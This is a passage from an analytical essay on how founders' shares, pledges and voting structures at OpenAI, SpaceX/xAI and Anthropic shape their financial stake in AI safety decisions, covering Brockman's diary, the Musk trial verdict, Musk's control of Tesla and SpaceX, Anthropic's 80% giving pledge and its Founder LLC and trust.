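They also couldn't see why Altman wanted the title of chief executive so much, and said that his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. But they credited him with holding firm on long-term control when they had been ready to ignore it. Altman's resistance to Musk may have come from the same worry about dictatorship, or from wanting the top job himself. In notes from a conversation that November, after the talks had failed, Altman said he had only weak views on the company's structure and cared most about keeping Brockman and Sutskever motivated.

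In the email, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that they had let the idea of "financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions. Their equity had seemed good enough, so they hadn't pressed Musk on control. This closely fits the pay-horizon argument, because people who expected to profit soon neglected a more distant danger. They may have misjudged their own reasons, and they also said they had kept quiet for fear of losing Musk. Still, the admission is some evidence for the argument, because it was embarrassing and concerned a specific question they had failed to raise. The effect lasted only weeks, after which they objected to Musk's control anyway, at the risk of losing their largest donor, and offered to give up their equity if that would keep him.

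Musk ended the talks the same day. He wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" paying for their start-up. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

OpenAI says the talks failed because it would not give Musk control. The emails largely support this. Musk had already arranged the registration of a for-profit company for OpenAI on 15 September, so he did not object to one in principle. But his complaint about free funding was also reasonable, because he had given millions of dollars to a charity whose other founders were now discussing a business in which they would own shares.

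Musk then proposed moving OpenAI into Tesla, his electric-car company, which could pay for the computers. The others refused, and he left the board in February 2018. That December he said OpenAI had a 0% chance of mattering next to Google unless it changed dramatically, and told it to raise billions a year "immediately or forget it". OpenAI says it later offered him shares in its for-profit arm several times and that he turned them down.

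### Brockman's diary and his stake

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial in January 2026. Her ruling, published by FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), quotes the private notes that Musk's lawyers called Brockman's diary. In September 2017 Brockman wrote that this was the only chance "to get out from Elon", and wondered whether Musk was the leader he would pick. In the same entry he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought that accepting Musk's terms would ruin both the founders' ability to choose and "the economics".

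Brockman was therefore thinking about both control and money. In the email he signed that month, he and Sutskever admitted that the prospect of a financial return had influenced them, but they offered to give up their equity and named no sum. He may have meant the offer. But someone who read only the email would not have known that he was asking himself how to reach $1 billion, which is a reason to be careful with what other lab leaders say about their motives.

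The November notes did Brockman more damage in court. He and Altman had told Musk that they wanted to continue as a nonprofit. On 6 November Brockman wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a for-profit three months later, "then it was a lie". He added that taking the nonprofit from Musk and converting it without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". A few days later he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions" and that he and others had been thinking about switching to a for-profit.

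OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints more of the 6 November notes, which are less damaging in full. Brockman listed three options in order of preference: a for-profit with a suitable control structure, a well-funded nonprofit, and quitting to start something new. Sutskever felt it would be morally wrong to force Musk out. In context, the "morally bankrupt" line is a reason not to convert without Musk, and the founders kept trying to raise donations for some time afterwards. OpenAI argues that nobody lied to Musk, because nobody accepted his terms for staying a nonprofit. But its post doesn't give similar context for the question about $1 billion or the remark about making billions.

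At the trial in May 2026, Brockman said that his shares were worth nearly $30 billion and that he had put none of his own money into OpenAI, according to Newsday (2026). At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, his stake is about 3.5% of the company. He therefore gains or loses about $35 for every $1,000 change in the company's value, roughly ten times what Jensen and Murphy found for ordinary chief executives. A safety delay that cut OpenAI's value by 5% would cost him about $1.5 billion and would cost Altman nothing directly.

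Miami Herald's *Musk's lawyer pushes OpenAI's Brockman to give back $29 billion* reports that Molo, Musk's lawyer, asked Brockman why, if his goal had been $1 billion, he hadn't donated the other $29 billion of his stake to OpenAI's nonprofit. Brockman defended the stake as the result of "blood, sweat and tears" put in after Musk left, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Asked whether the stake contradicted his duty to humanity, he said no, because OpenAI had created the best-funded nonprofit in history. He also said that the money had always been an afterthought.

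The nonprofit's wealth is a decent defence of OpenAI's structure. Its stake was worth about $130 billion in January 2026, far more than donors were likely to give. OpenAI also needed shares to hire people. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that pay was almost the only reason it was losing candidates. But neither point explains why Brockman should keep $30 billion. His diary also makes it hard to believe that money was always an afterthought, because he asked in it how to reach $1 billion before OpenAI had a for-profit arm.

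Brockman also had financial ties to Altman. In 2017 Altman gave him a share, then worth $10 million, of his family office, the firm that manages Altman's investments. According to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026), Musk's wealth manager, Jared Birchall, warned Musk that the gift might give Brockman "a greater allegiance to Sam". Musk forwarded the message to Brockman with two question marks. Brockman also owns shares in Helion and in the chipmaker Cerebras, and he held the Cerebras shares while OpenAI was discussing buying the company.

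The $10 million gift meant that Brockman was not financially neutral between Altman and Musk in 2017, when both wanted to be chief executive. The amount is trivial next to a $30 billion stake in OpenAI, but there were no OpenAI shares yet. Nobody has shown that the gift changed Brockman's mind, and the "Honest Thoughts" email criticised Altman as well as Musk.

### The verdict, and what a diary line can prove

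Musk told the jury that he was defending OpenAI's original safety mission. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). The jury did not choose between these accounts. In less than two hours, it decided unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The nine jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

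Musk had three years to sue, and he filed in 2024. According to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026), the jury found that he had known about the restructuring plans as early as 2021. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed Musk's claims. Musk promised to appeal.

No court has decided whether Brockman betrayed OpenAI's mission for money. The January ruling doesn't settle the question, because at that stage a judge decides only whether there is enough evidence for a trial. The judge must also read that evidence in the way most favourable to the side resisting dismissal, which was Musk's.

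Brockman's diary shows that he wanted to be very rich in 2017 and that this was one of his reasons for preferring some arrangements to others. It can't show how much this influenced him, because he had other reasons for wanting a for-profit. All the founders believed AGI would cost billions of dollars, so Brockman would have needed investors even if he had cared only about the mission.

Brockman's sentence about $1 billion is even weaker evidence about safety decisions made years later. He was writing about who would own a small research lab, long before OpenAI had a popular product to rush out. In January 2018, he wrote to Musk that OpenAI should put more effort into safety and must not "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". He was trying to keep Musk as a donor, and Musk worried about exactly that, so this shouldn't count for too much. But it would be odd to treat one sentence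 about money as showing his real motive and dismiss everything he wrote about catastrophe as insincere.

Brockman's stake is now worth about thirty times the $1 billion he asked about in 2017. If that amount was enough for him, money should have stopped affecting his decisions long ago. If his ambitions grew with his shares, as people's often do, he may still want more. We can't tell which from notes written in 2017. A private note about a particular launch would be more useful if it showed that Brockman believed OpenAI should wait and knew that waiting would cost him money.

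### Musk's demand for votes at Tesla

Musk has asked for control of AI at Tesla too, and much more openly. In January 2024 he wrote on X that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics unless he had about 25% of the votes. He then owned about 13%, having sold billions of dollars' worth of shares in 2022, the year he bought Twitter (now X). He said that 25% would make him influential but still let other shareholders overrule him, and that without it he would prefer to build such products outside Tesla.

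This is the same percentage he had called his minimum comfort level on OpenAI's board. It may be a coincidence, but he seems to have had a fairly stable idea of how much say he needs, at least in public companies and on large boards. He had also initially wanted a majority at OpenAI.

On a call with Tesla investors in October 2025, Musk said he didn't plan to spend the money from a new pay award. He said he wanted a strong influence over the "robot army" that Tesla might build, and worried that shareholders could otherwise remove him after he had built it. Shareholders approved the award in November with more than 75% of the votes cast. It offers him up to 423.7 million shares in twelve parts, enough to raise his stake in the company to roughly 25%.

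Musk earns the first part of the award if Tesla's market value reaches $2 trillion and the company meets one operating target. The last part requires a market value of $8.5 trillion, at which point the whole award would be worth about $1 trillion. The operating targets include delivering 20 million vehicles and a million robots, putting a million robotaxis into service, and reaching various levels of profit. Any shares he earns early vest only after seven and a half to ten years.

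This means Musk must wait unusually long for his pay. If he launched an unsafe robotaxi to lift next quarter's share price, the accidents and lawsuits would probably come before he could sell the shares. But he earns those shares by building robots and robotaxis in enormous numbers, so he has little financial reason to hold back a product he thinks is safe enough. If it proved unsafe, he would lose money as Tesla's value fell, but he would not bear the full harm to people outside the company.

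Each ordinary Tesla share brings both votes and money, so the award can't show which Musk wants. His remarks from January 2024 are more informative. He wrote that he would have accepted a second class of shares with extra votes, which would have given him influence without making him so much richer, but understood that Tesla could not create one after listing. He would have had little reason to suggest this if control were just an excuse to ask for money. However, he gave up nothing by suggesting it, because he believed it was impossible.

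### xAI inside SpaceX

At SpaceX, his rocket company, Musk has the kind of shares he said he would have accepted at Tesla. SpaceX has bought xAI, the AI lab he started in 2023, which had just merged with X. His control of SpaceX therefore extends to a frontier lab.

SpaceX's Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each, and its Class B shares carry ten. Before the stock-market listing of June 2026, Musk held 12.3% of Class A and 93.6% of Class B, which gave him 85.1% of the votes, according to investingLive's *SpaceX files for Nasdaq IPO with Musk retaining 85.1% voting control* (2026). Selling new shares would reduce this to a little over 82%, according to the June prospectus described in JBizNews' *Going Public, Staying in Command* (2026). SpaceX is also a "controlled company", which exempts it from Nasdaq's rule that most directors must be independent.

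Musk's equity stake in SpaceX is about half as large as his share of the votes. The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) put the stake at about 42% in April. Roytburg's *SpaceX reveals its share price and record valuation* (2026) gives the offer price as $135 a share, which valued the company at $1.77 trillion. A 42% stake would be worth about $740 billion at that price, although the new shares diluted his stake a little. His 2025 salary from SpaceX, which Reuters' Wang reported as $54,080, is negligible by comparison.

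If a safety delay cut SpaceX's value by 5%, Musk would lose about $37 billion, roughly 25 times Brockman's loss from the same percentage fall at OpenAI. A delay at xAI alone might have a smaller effect, because SpaceX also earns money from rockets and satellites. Anthropic, one of xAI's rivals, also pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). That would come to $15 billion a year, compared with SpaceX's total revenue of $18.67 billion in 2025. If every lab slowed down, Musk could therefore lose money on a competitor's AI as well as his own.

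### Whether Musk wants control more than money

Musk's break with OpenAI looks like the best kind of evidence for this reading, a case in which he gave up a large sum to keep control. He testified that he had given OpenAI $38 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. He could probably have had a large minority stake in the new company, where Brockman's 3.5% is now worth almost $30 billion. He left instead, and later refused shares that would have come without control.

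However, nobody knew in 2018 what those shares would be worth, and Musk thought OpenAI was going to fail, so he wouldn't have thought he was giving up much by turning them down. He also had a commercial reason to leave, because he intended to build AGI at Tesla, where he already owned a large stake. His later refusals are somewhat better evidence of non-financial motives if OpenAI repeated the offer after its prospects had improved, but OpenAI gives no dates or amounts.

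SpaceX offers a different kind of test, because its share structure separates votes from money. If one person held all the ten-vote Class B shares and everyone else held one-vote shares, that person would need only one share in eleven, or about 9% of the company, for half of the votes, since the ten votes on that share would equal the combined votes on the other ten. Musk would need slightly more, because other insiders also hold some Class B shares, but he could still keep his majority after parting with well over half of his stake, and he would have no use for those shares if he wanted only control.

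Musk may not want the money for himself. In 2017 he told his co-founders that he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars, and he may now think it will cost much more. Money would then be a means to a legacy, or to a future he believes in. He would still have less to spend on that future if SpaceX's value fell, so he would have a reason to object to a costly safety delay even if he spent none of the money on himself.

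The evidence suggests that Musk makes control a condition of his involvement and is happy to take the money as well. He asked for a majority at OpenAI and left when he couldn't get it, threatened to build AI elsewhere if Tesla didn't give him more votes, and kept over four-fifths of the votes at SpaceX. None of these cases shows him giving up money he expected to receive. He might plausibly choose control over a fortune, but he has arranged his companies so that he can have both.

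Musk's control affects safety decisions at xAI whatever his motives. Altman has to keep the support of employees and investors who may want to sell their shares, whereas Musk could delay a model for a year without risking his job. SpaceX lost $4.27 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so other shareholders may well want faster returns from AI, but they can't outvote him. They also couldn't stop him from releasing a model they thought was dangerous. A SpaceX shareholder who disagrees with Musk can only sell, whereas Sutskever and Brockman could refuse to join a company on his terms in 2017.

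## Anthropic's co-founders: their shares and the 80% pledge

Musk has kept both his shares and his votes. The seven people who left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 have also kept nearly all their shares so far, but they say they will give most of them away. If they do, they will have a much smaller financial interest in the lab they run, though each will still have billions of dollars.

### What the founders promised

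Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the pledge widely known in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the risks of AI dated 26 January 2026. He wrote, "All of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of our wealth." This wording suggests that the seven had made the pledge earlier, perhaps only to one another, but he gave no date.

The sentence gives no deadline or recipients. It is also unclear what the 80% applies to. Amodei wrote of wealth, while an Associated Press report carried by KSL in November describes a promise to give away 80% of the founders' equity. If a founder sells shares, a promise about wealth covers the cash from the sale, but a promise about equity may cover only the remaining shares.

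Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes the company to investors before its shares go on sale, calls the pledges voluntary, revocable and not legally binding. A founder who had a change of mind could therefore keep everything, and no charity could enforce the pledge. But lawyers would want that wording even if the founders were sincere, so it is poor evidence of what the founders intend.

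The value of the promised gift has risen sharply since January. *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) cited a Forbes estimate of $3.7 billion for each founder, which did not reflect talks that would nearly double Anthropic's valuation. By November, Amodei's shares were worth more than five times that estimate, so he could give away 80% of them and still have slightly more than Forbes thought he owned when he published the essay.

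### What the founders own and what they sold

Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026. The table combines that price with the holdings that Financial Express took from the prospectus.

| Co-founder | Role at Anthropic | Shares after the offering | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | 237.3 million | $19.7 billion |
| Daniela Amodei | President and board chair | 238.0 million | $19.8 billion |
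| Tom Brown | Chief compute officer | 240.8 million | $20.0 billion |
| Jack Clark | Head of the Anthropic Institute | 238.9 million | $19.8 billion |
| Jared Kaplan | Chief science officer | 239.0 million | $19.8 billion |
| Sam McCandlish | Chief architect | 240.0 million | $19.9 billion |
| Christopher Olah | Head of interpretability research | 239.5 million | $19.9 billion |

These values are slightly too high because each holding includes about 2.2 million share options, which the owner must pay a set price to turn into shares, and 639,500 restricted stock units, which become shares only when certain conditions are met. The options make up less than 1% of each holding, so the totals would barely change even if the options were worthless.

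Each founder sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering, for about $280 million. Anthropic first proposed a price of $70 to $78 per share, and at the $74 midpoint that many shares would bring in $250 million, as Astera's *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу* reported. The founders probably agreed on a sum and calculated the number of shares from it. Under the initial terms, existing shareholders were to sell about 24 million shares in total, almost all of them from the seven founders.

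The co-founders sold only 1.4% of their holdings, so they were evidently in no rush to cash out. But this is weak evidence about their motives, because founders who sell heavily when a company lists tend to frighten the investors they want to attract. And $280 million is enough to buy almost anything a person might want, even if the rest stays in Anthropic for decades.

Published figures for each founder's share of Anthropic range from 1.6% to 3.7%, mostly because they measure different things. Before the offering, each founder held between 3.6% and 3.7% of the Class A shares, which are only one of several kinds. Amodei's portion of Class A fell from 3.6% to 3.2% after the offering. The 1.6% figure is the percentage of Anthropic's total voting power that each founder's own shares carry. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic’s seven cofounders each see net worth more than double to $16.6B* (2026) reports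 that Forbes put each founder's ownership of the whole company at just over 1.7% in May. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put Amodei's share at about 2%.

Amodei's share count implies a smaller stake than either estimate of his ownership. *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic committed 5% of its shares, about 847 million, to a charitable fund in October. That implies a total of about 16.9 billion shares, of which Amodei's 240.6 million were 1.4%. Anthropic then raised about $107 billion from the offering and a private sale of shares. If the private buyers also paid the offering price of $83 a share, this added roughly 1.3 billion shares, bringing the total to about 18.2 billion and Amodei's stake to 1.3%. At $83 each, 18.2 billion shares are worth $1.5 trillion, which matches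 the valuation reported at the listing.

### What a fall in value would cost Amodei

At the offering price, Amodei's pledge covers $15.8 billion of his $19.7 billion in shares and leaves him $3.9 billion. If a safety delay cut Anthropic's value by 5%, his shares would lose about $985 million in value. If he counted only the unpledged fifth as his own, he would lose $197 million and the charities would lose the other $788 million.

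The gift would reduce his dollar sensitivity by the same proportion, from about $13 to $2.60 for each $1,000 change in Anthropic's value. That is less than the $3.25 that Jensen and Murphy found for ordinary chief executives, although a $197 million loss is far more than most of those executives could have suffered. Whether the smaller loss would also matter less to him depends on how much he values each dollar he keeps.

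Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading and fell 13% on the second, as investors sold AI stocks generally. The fall cut the value of Amodei's holding by about $3 billion, three times the loss from the 5% delay. When the price moves this much for reasons outside the company, he may find it hard to tell what a particular safety decision cost him.

The calculation for the unpledged fifth also assumes that he is certain to give away the rest, which he may not be, since the pledge is revocable. If there were a one in four chance that he would keep the pledged shares, a 5% fall would cost him $394 million on average, twice as much as if he were certain to donate them. Until he hands over the shares, the 80% pledge therefore reduces his financial motive by less than 80%.

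### What they have given so far

The clearest sign of a completed gift is a block of 4,621,120 Anthropic shares in donor-advised funds. Donors give assets to these charitable accounts irrevocably but keep a say in where the money goes and when. The prospectus lists the shares because Amodei has the right to vote them. At $83 a share, they were worth about $384 million.

Amodei may have donated these shares himself, but his right to vote them doesn't prove it, since a company can also ask for the votes on shares that its employees give away. If they were all his, he had given away about 2% of his combined holding, compared with the 80% he promised. The donation would also have left his influence over Anthropic unchanged, because he holds irrevocable proxies to vote the shares. He wrote in the essay that people at the forefront of the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth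 and their power", but he has kept the votes on the shares these funds hold, and the seven founders will together hold a majority of the votes on most shareholder matters even after they donate their shares.

Comparing the seven co-founders' stakes gives a rough check on how much they have given away. The stakes differ by less than 2%, which suggests they started out equal. If so, a founder who had already given away a large part of their stake would hold noticeably less than the others. So either all seven have given away similar amounts, or none has given much from these holdings.

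The co-founders have had few chances to give since the listing. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL. Such restrictions, called lock-ups, usually apply to founders too, and are meant to prevent insiders from selling large numbers of shares soon after a listing. A lack of large gifts in November 2026 therefore does not show that the founders have broken their pledge. But the shares already in donor-advised funds show that at least some donations were possible before the listing.

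Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit before the listing. Their spokesperson told the New York Times that they had done so the previous year to avoid profiting from it personally. They don't run Anthropic, so the transfer isn't evidence of how its leaders make safety decisions, but it does show that large shareholders could give up their shares before a listing if they wanted to.

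American tax law makes giving shares cheaper than selling them and donating the cash. A donor who gives shares held for more than a year owes no capital gains tax and can usually deduct their market value from taxable income. If Amodei's shares cost him almost nothing, selling the pledged $15.8 billion of shares would create a tax bill of about $3.7 billion at the top federal rate of 23.8%. If he gives the shares directly, he avoids that bill and the charities receive the full amount.

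The income-tax deduction is worth much less to Amodei. Donors who give shares to public charities and donor-advised funds can generally deduct only up to 30% of their income in a year, though they can carry any excess forward for up to five more years. If the $280 million from the share sale were Amodei's only income in 2026, he could deduct about $84 million that year, or half a percent of his pledge. He would also owe no capital gains tax if he kept his shares, so tax savings can't make the pledge profitable, though they can affect when he gives and in what form.

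Putting shares in a donor-advised fund would fulfil the pledge, but the money might not reach a working charity. American law sets no deadline for such a fund to make grants. The fund could also keep the donation in Anthropic stock for years, and a donor who cared about future grants would then still have a reason to want a high share price.

### Where the money might go

The founders' pledge is worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to KSL. This is consistent with the value of the shares they kept, 80% of which is $111 billion. The founders have not said how they will divide the money. In his essay, Amodei praises the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR, the American government's programme against HIV, for saving tens of millions of lives, which suggests he may favour global health.

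Charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most cost-effective ways of doing good, may also benefit. Kaplan has said that he and Amodei got to know each other as doctoral students when they shared a car to an event and spent the drive discussing which charitable causes could do the most good. The evidence about Anthropic's employees is somewhat stronger: TechCrunch's interviews indicate that their donations will probably go to groups in effective altruism and AI safety research, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*.

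In November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said that at least one Anthropic co-founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children. The gift may well help those children. It would also please an administration that has a large say in how the government regulates Anthropic, and the founder may have had both in mind.

The pledge does not stop the founders from funding work that helps Anthropic. Grants for AI safety research could pay for methods that Anthropic then uses in its models, and could train researchers it later hires. This research might also benefit everyone else, so Anthropic's gain does not mean the grants would be wasted. However, if people from one AI company paid for most safety work, organisations that wanted grants might prefer technical research to campaigns for strict regulation or a halt to AI development. This could happen without any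 founder asking for it, because applicants can guess what a donor from the industry would rather not fund.

The pledge is large enough to make this a practical concern. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that Tuna and Moskovitz set up, has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 across all its causes, including global health, animal welfare and AI safety. If Anthropic's co-founders gave 10% of their pledge to AI safety, that cause alone would receive about $11 billion.

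### The employee match and the Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic also matches shares that its employees give to charity. UA.News reports that the company adds three shares for each share given by longer-serving employees and one for each share given by newer staff. Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares for pledges that employees made before 30 September. TechCrunch estimates that those employees may have promised about $23 billion and that the match could be worth about $53 billion.

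The founders have pledged about 1.3 billion shares, more than twice the number in the reserve, so the match can't cover their pledge in full, even before counting other employees' donations.

The match may make employees who care about charity want a higher share price even more. Under the most generous terms, an employee who gives one share sends four to charity, so a $10 rise in the price adds $40 to the donation, compared with a $10 gain for an employee who kept the share. Generous employees might therefore be more reluctant to accept a safety delay that lowers the company's value, at least if they believe their chosen charities will do a lot of good with the money.

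Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a charitable fund, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The company wholly owns the fund, so the fund's money is separate from the founders' gifts. The fund may make grants to nonprofits or pay people whose jobs AI has disrupted, and its first commitment was $200 million for research on AI's effects on workers. The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund* reports that the fund may not use its shares for lobbying or political contributions, a restriction that doesn't apply to the founders' personal wealth.

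Each time Anthropic's valuation rises by more than 50%, the fund could receive another 2% of the company's shares, at the board's discretion. The next threshold is a share price of about $124.50. Like the employee match, this gives people who care about the fund's work a reason to want Anthropic to grow. It may also reassure investors, since the largest donations come only after their shares have gained value.

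Dagens PS's *Anthropic ger bort fem procent* says that about 20% of Anthropic is now dedicated to public benefit, counting earlier commitments. The fund, the founders' pledge, the employees' promises and the match add up to roughly 18%, so the claim is reasonable if everyone keeps their promises. The largest part is the founders' pledge, at about 8% of the company before the offering, and the founders are free to withdraw it.

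### Amodei's account of his motives

Amodei says little about wanting to be rich. In a 2025 interview with Big Technology, he said that the internet boom of his school years hardly interested him because he wanted to discover "fundamental scientific truth". He credited his parents with giving him a strong sense of responsibility. Long before Anthropic existed, he also signed the Giving What We Can pledge, whose members promise at least a tenth of their income to charity. The pledge is better evidence of generosity than anything he has written as a billionaire, because he had no AI company to promote when he signed it.

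The event Amodei describes as most important is his father's death from a rare illness in 2006. He was then a graduate student at Princeton, and he moved from theoretical physics to biology. The illness killed half of its patients at the time, but within four years a new treatment let doctors cure 95% of them. Amodei later came to think that biology was too complex for human researchers alone, and that AI might do the work of thousands of them.

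This history gives Amodei a personal reason to want AI to advance quickly. He told Big Technology that he gets "really angry" when people call him a doomer who wants to slow things down, because his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Someone with this motive could find a long safety delay painful even if he owned no shares, because he would think of patients who might die waiting for new treatments. But he might accept the delay if he thought that rushing could kill many more people.

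He explains the pledge as a response to inequality. He fears "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", and thinks rich people have an obligation to help prevent it. He contrasts today's technology billionaires with Rockefeller and Carnegie, who, he says, felt they owed something to society. He doesn't claim that he made the pledge to make himself more careful with AI, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a deliberate safety measure and judge it by its effect on his incentives.

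But he thinks money distorts decisions about AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his warning that AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilisation will struggle to restrain it at all. He was writing about trillions of dollars a year, which would tempt companies and governments as well as individual founders. If he is right, Anthropic will face that temptation even if all seven founders give away everything they own.

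The prospectus gives another possible reason the founders want to stay in charge. It calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. People who believe that about themselves might find it very hard to hand over control, even if they could give away a fortune quite easily.

### Publicity, recruitment and sincerity

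Amodei's essay can also be read partly as marketing. Quartz called it a "positioning statement" in which a billionaire asks society to restrain a technology his own company is racing to build. Quartz was criticizing the whole essay, in which the pledge takes up only part of a sentence.

The pledge may also help Anthropic recruit. The company competes for researchers who could earn fortunes elsewhere, and some of them care a great deal about charity or AI risk. They may prefer to work for people who have promised to give away most of their money, particularly if the company will multiply the researchers' own donations. The pledge could also help Anthropic with customers and politicians who distrust AI billionaires. These benefits don't imply that the founders are insincere, since a pledge can attract recruits because they have reason to believe it.

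If the founders wanted only publicity, though, they could have promised half instead of 80%. That would have sounded generous and matched what the Giving Pledge asks of its signatories. The extra 30% is worth about $6 billion to each of them at the offering price. But they give up that money only if they keep the promise, and they have already had most of the publicity. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

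The founders' sincerity will be easier to judge once the lock-up ends. If they soon move most of the pledged shares into charities or donor-advised funds, they won't be able to get the money back, which someone interested only in publicity would be unlikely to accept. A delay would be harder to interpret. A founder who expects Anthropic's shares to keep rising might wait in order to give more later, and might be right to, but a founder who had decided to keep the money could give the same explanation.

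## Who votes at Anthropic after the founders give their shares away

Anthropic's co-founders can keep their giving pledge and still control most shareholder votes. Founders who give away 80% of their shares normally give away 80% of their votes too, but Anthropic's co-founders jointly hold a single share, through an entity called Founder LLC, that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. That percentage stays the same however many other shares they sell or donate, and the share has no claim on the company's profits.

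Anthropic filed confidentially for its listing on 1 June, as Fortune (2026) reported, and later published all seven drafts of its prospectus. A deal lawyer who compares them in The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) finds no founder share in the first. That draft left control with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and elect a majority of its board. A later amendment added the founder share.

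The founders therefore secured a guaranteed majority months after Amodei had written about giving away his money. But the timing has an ordinary explanation, since the same lawyer advises founders to settle control before going public. Changing the voting rules later invites lawsuits, and Cloudflare's founders are in court for trying to change theirs seven years after their company listed.

### Five classes of shares

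Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and only Class A and Class N give their owners a claim on profits. The table combines NDTV Profit's summary of the filing with thezvi's close reading.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon, and the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
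| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has one share | Elects and removes a majority of directors, with almost no other votes | No |
| F | Founder LLC, which has one share | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |

Class N shares generally become Class A shares when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Google can't vote its Class N shares, but a pension fund that bought them could. Such sales would increase the number of Class A votes, so each would count for less, while the Class F share would stay at 50.1%.

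Musk and Zuckerberg also have far more votes than their stakes alone would give them, but their extra votes come with valuable shares, and they would lose control if they gave enough of those away. Anthropic's founders could in principle give away all their other shares and still hold the Class F share. Anthropic told investors that its structure has no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

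### How a shareholder vote works

Suppose a group of investment funds proposes that Anthropic release new models faster. Class A shareholders together have 49.9% of the votes. Founder LLC has the rest, and each founder still in it has one vote on how to use them, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Amodei gets no extra vote for being chief executive. He and his sister Daniela would need support from at least two of the other five founders to decide how the LLC votes.

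Any four of the seven founders can direct the whole Class F share, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If four founders opposed the funds' proposal, it would fail by 50.1% to 49.9%, even if every Class A share were voted for it, including those of the other three founders. The company warns in the prospectus that buyers of Class A shares can't change the result of such a vote "regardless of how they vote".

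The founders also have votes from their own Class A shares, about 1.6% of the total each, or 11% together. When all seven agree, they have about 61% of the votes. If they gave away 80% of their Class A shares and the votes that came with them, they would still have a little over 52%.

If the founders split evenly, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as everyone else's shares. A tie can't happen while all seven founders vote, but it could if one left or abstained. This is the only case in which outside investors could decide a general vote.

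Benjamin Mann helped start Anthropic but has no vote in Founder LLC because he isn't a member. He has worked at the company since January 2021, and Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that people often call him a co-founder.

### What the trust can do

Anthropic's managers, not its shareholders, decide when to release a model, and they answer to the board. The trust elects four of the seven directors, so it formally has more influence over safety decisions than Founder LLC. Founder LLC's majority determines who fills the other three seats, two of which are held by Dario and Daniela Amodei.

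The trust owns no equity and has no expiry date. Anthropic intends it to have five trustees. Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader, chairs it, and its members include Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes that directors appointed by the trust became a majority of the board only on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined.

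The trust can't dismiss Amodei directly. In 2023 an Anthropic spokesperson said that the trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. NDTV Profit describes similar powers in the 2026 prospectus. But a board can normally dismiss its chief executive, so the trust could elect four directors willing to dismiss Amodei, and replace any who refused.

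Those directors would have to decide for themselves, because they owe legal duties to the company and its shareholders as well as its public purpose. They couldn't dismiss Amodei merely because the trustees asked them to.

After OpenAI's board fired Altman, Anthropic's customers and investors worried that the same thing could happen at Anthropic. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts that Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told them it couldn't. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that it could. Israel needed to reassure worried clients, and Hadfield's answer fits the trust's powers better.

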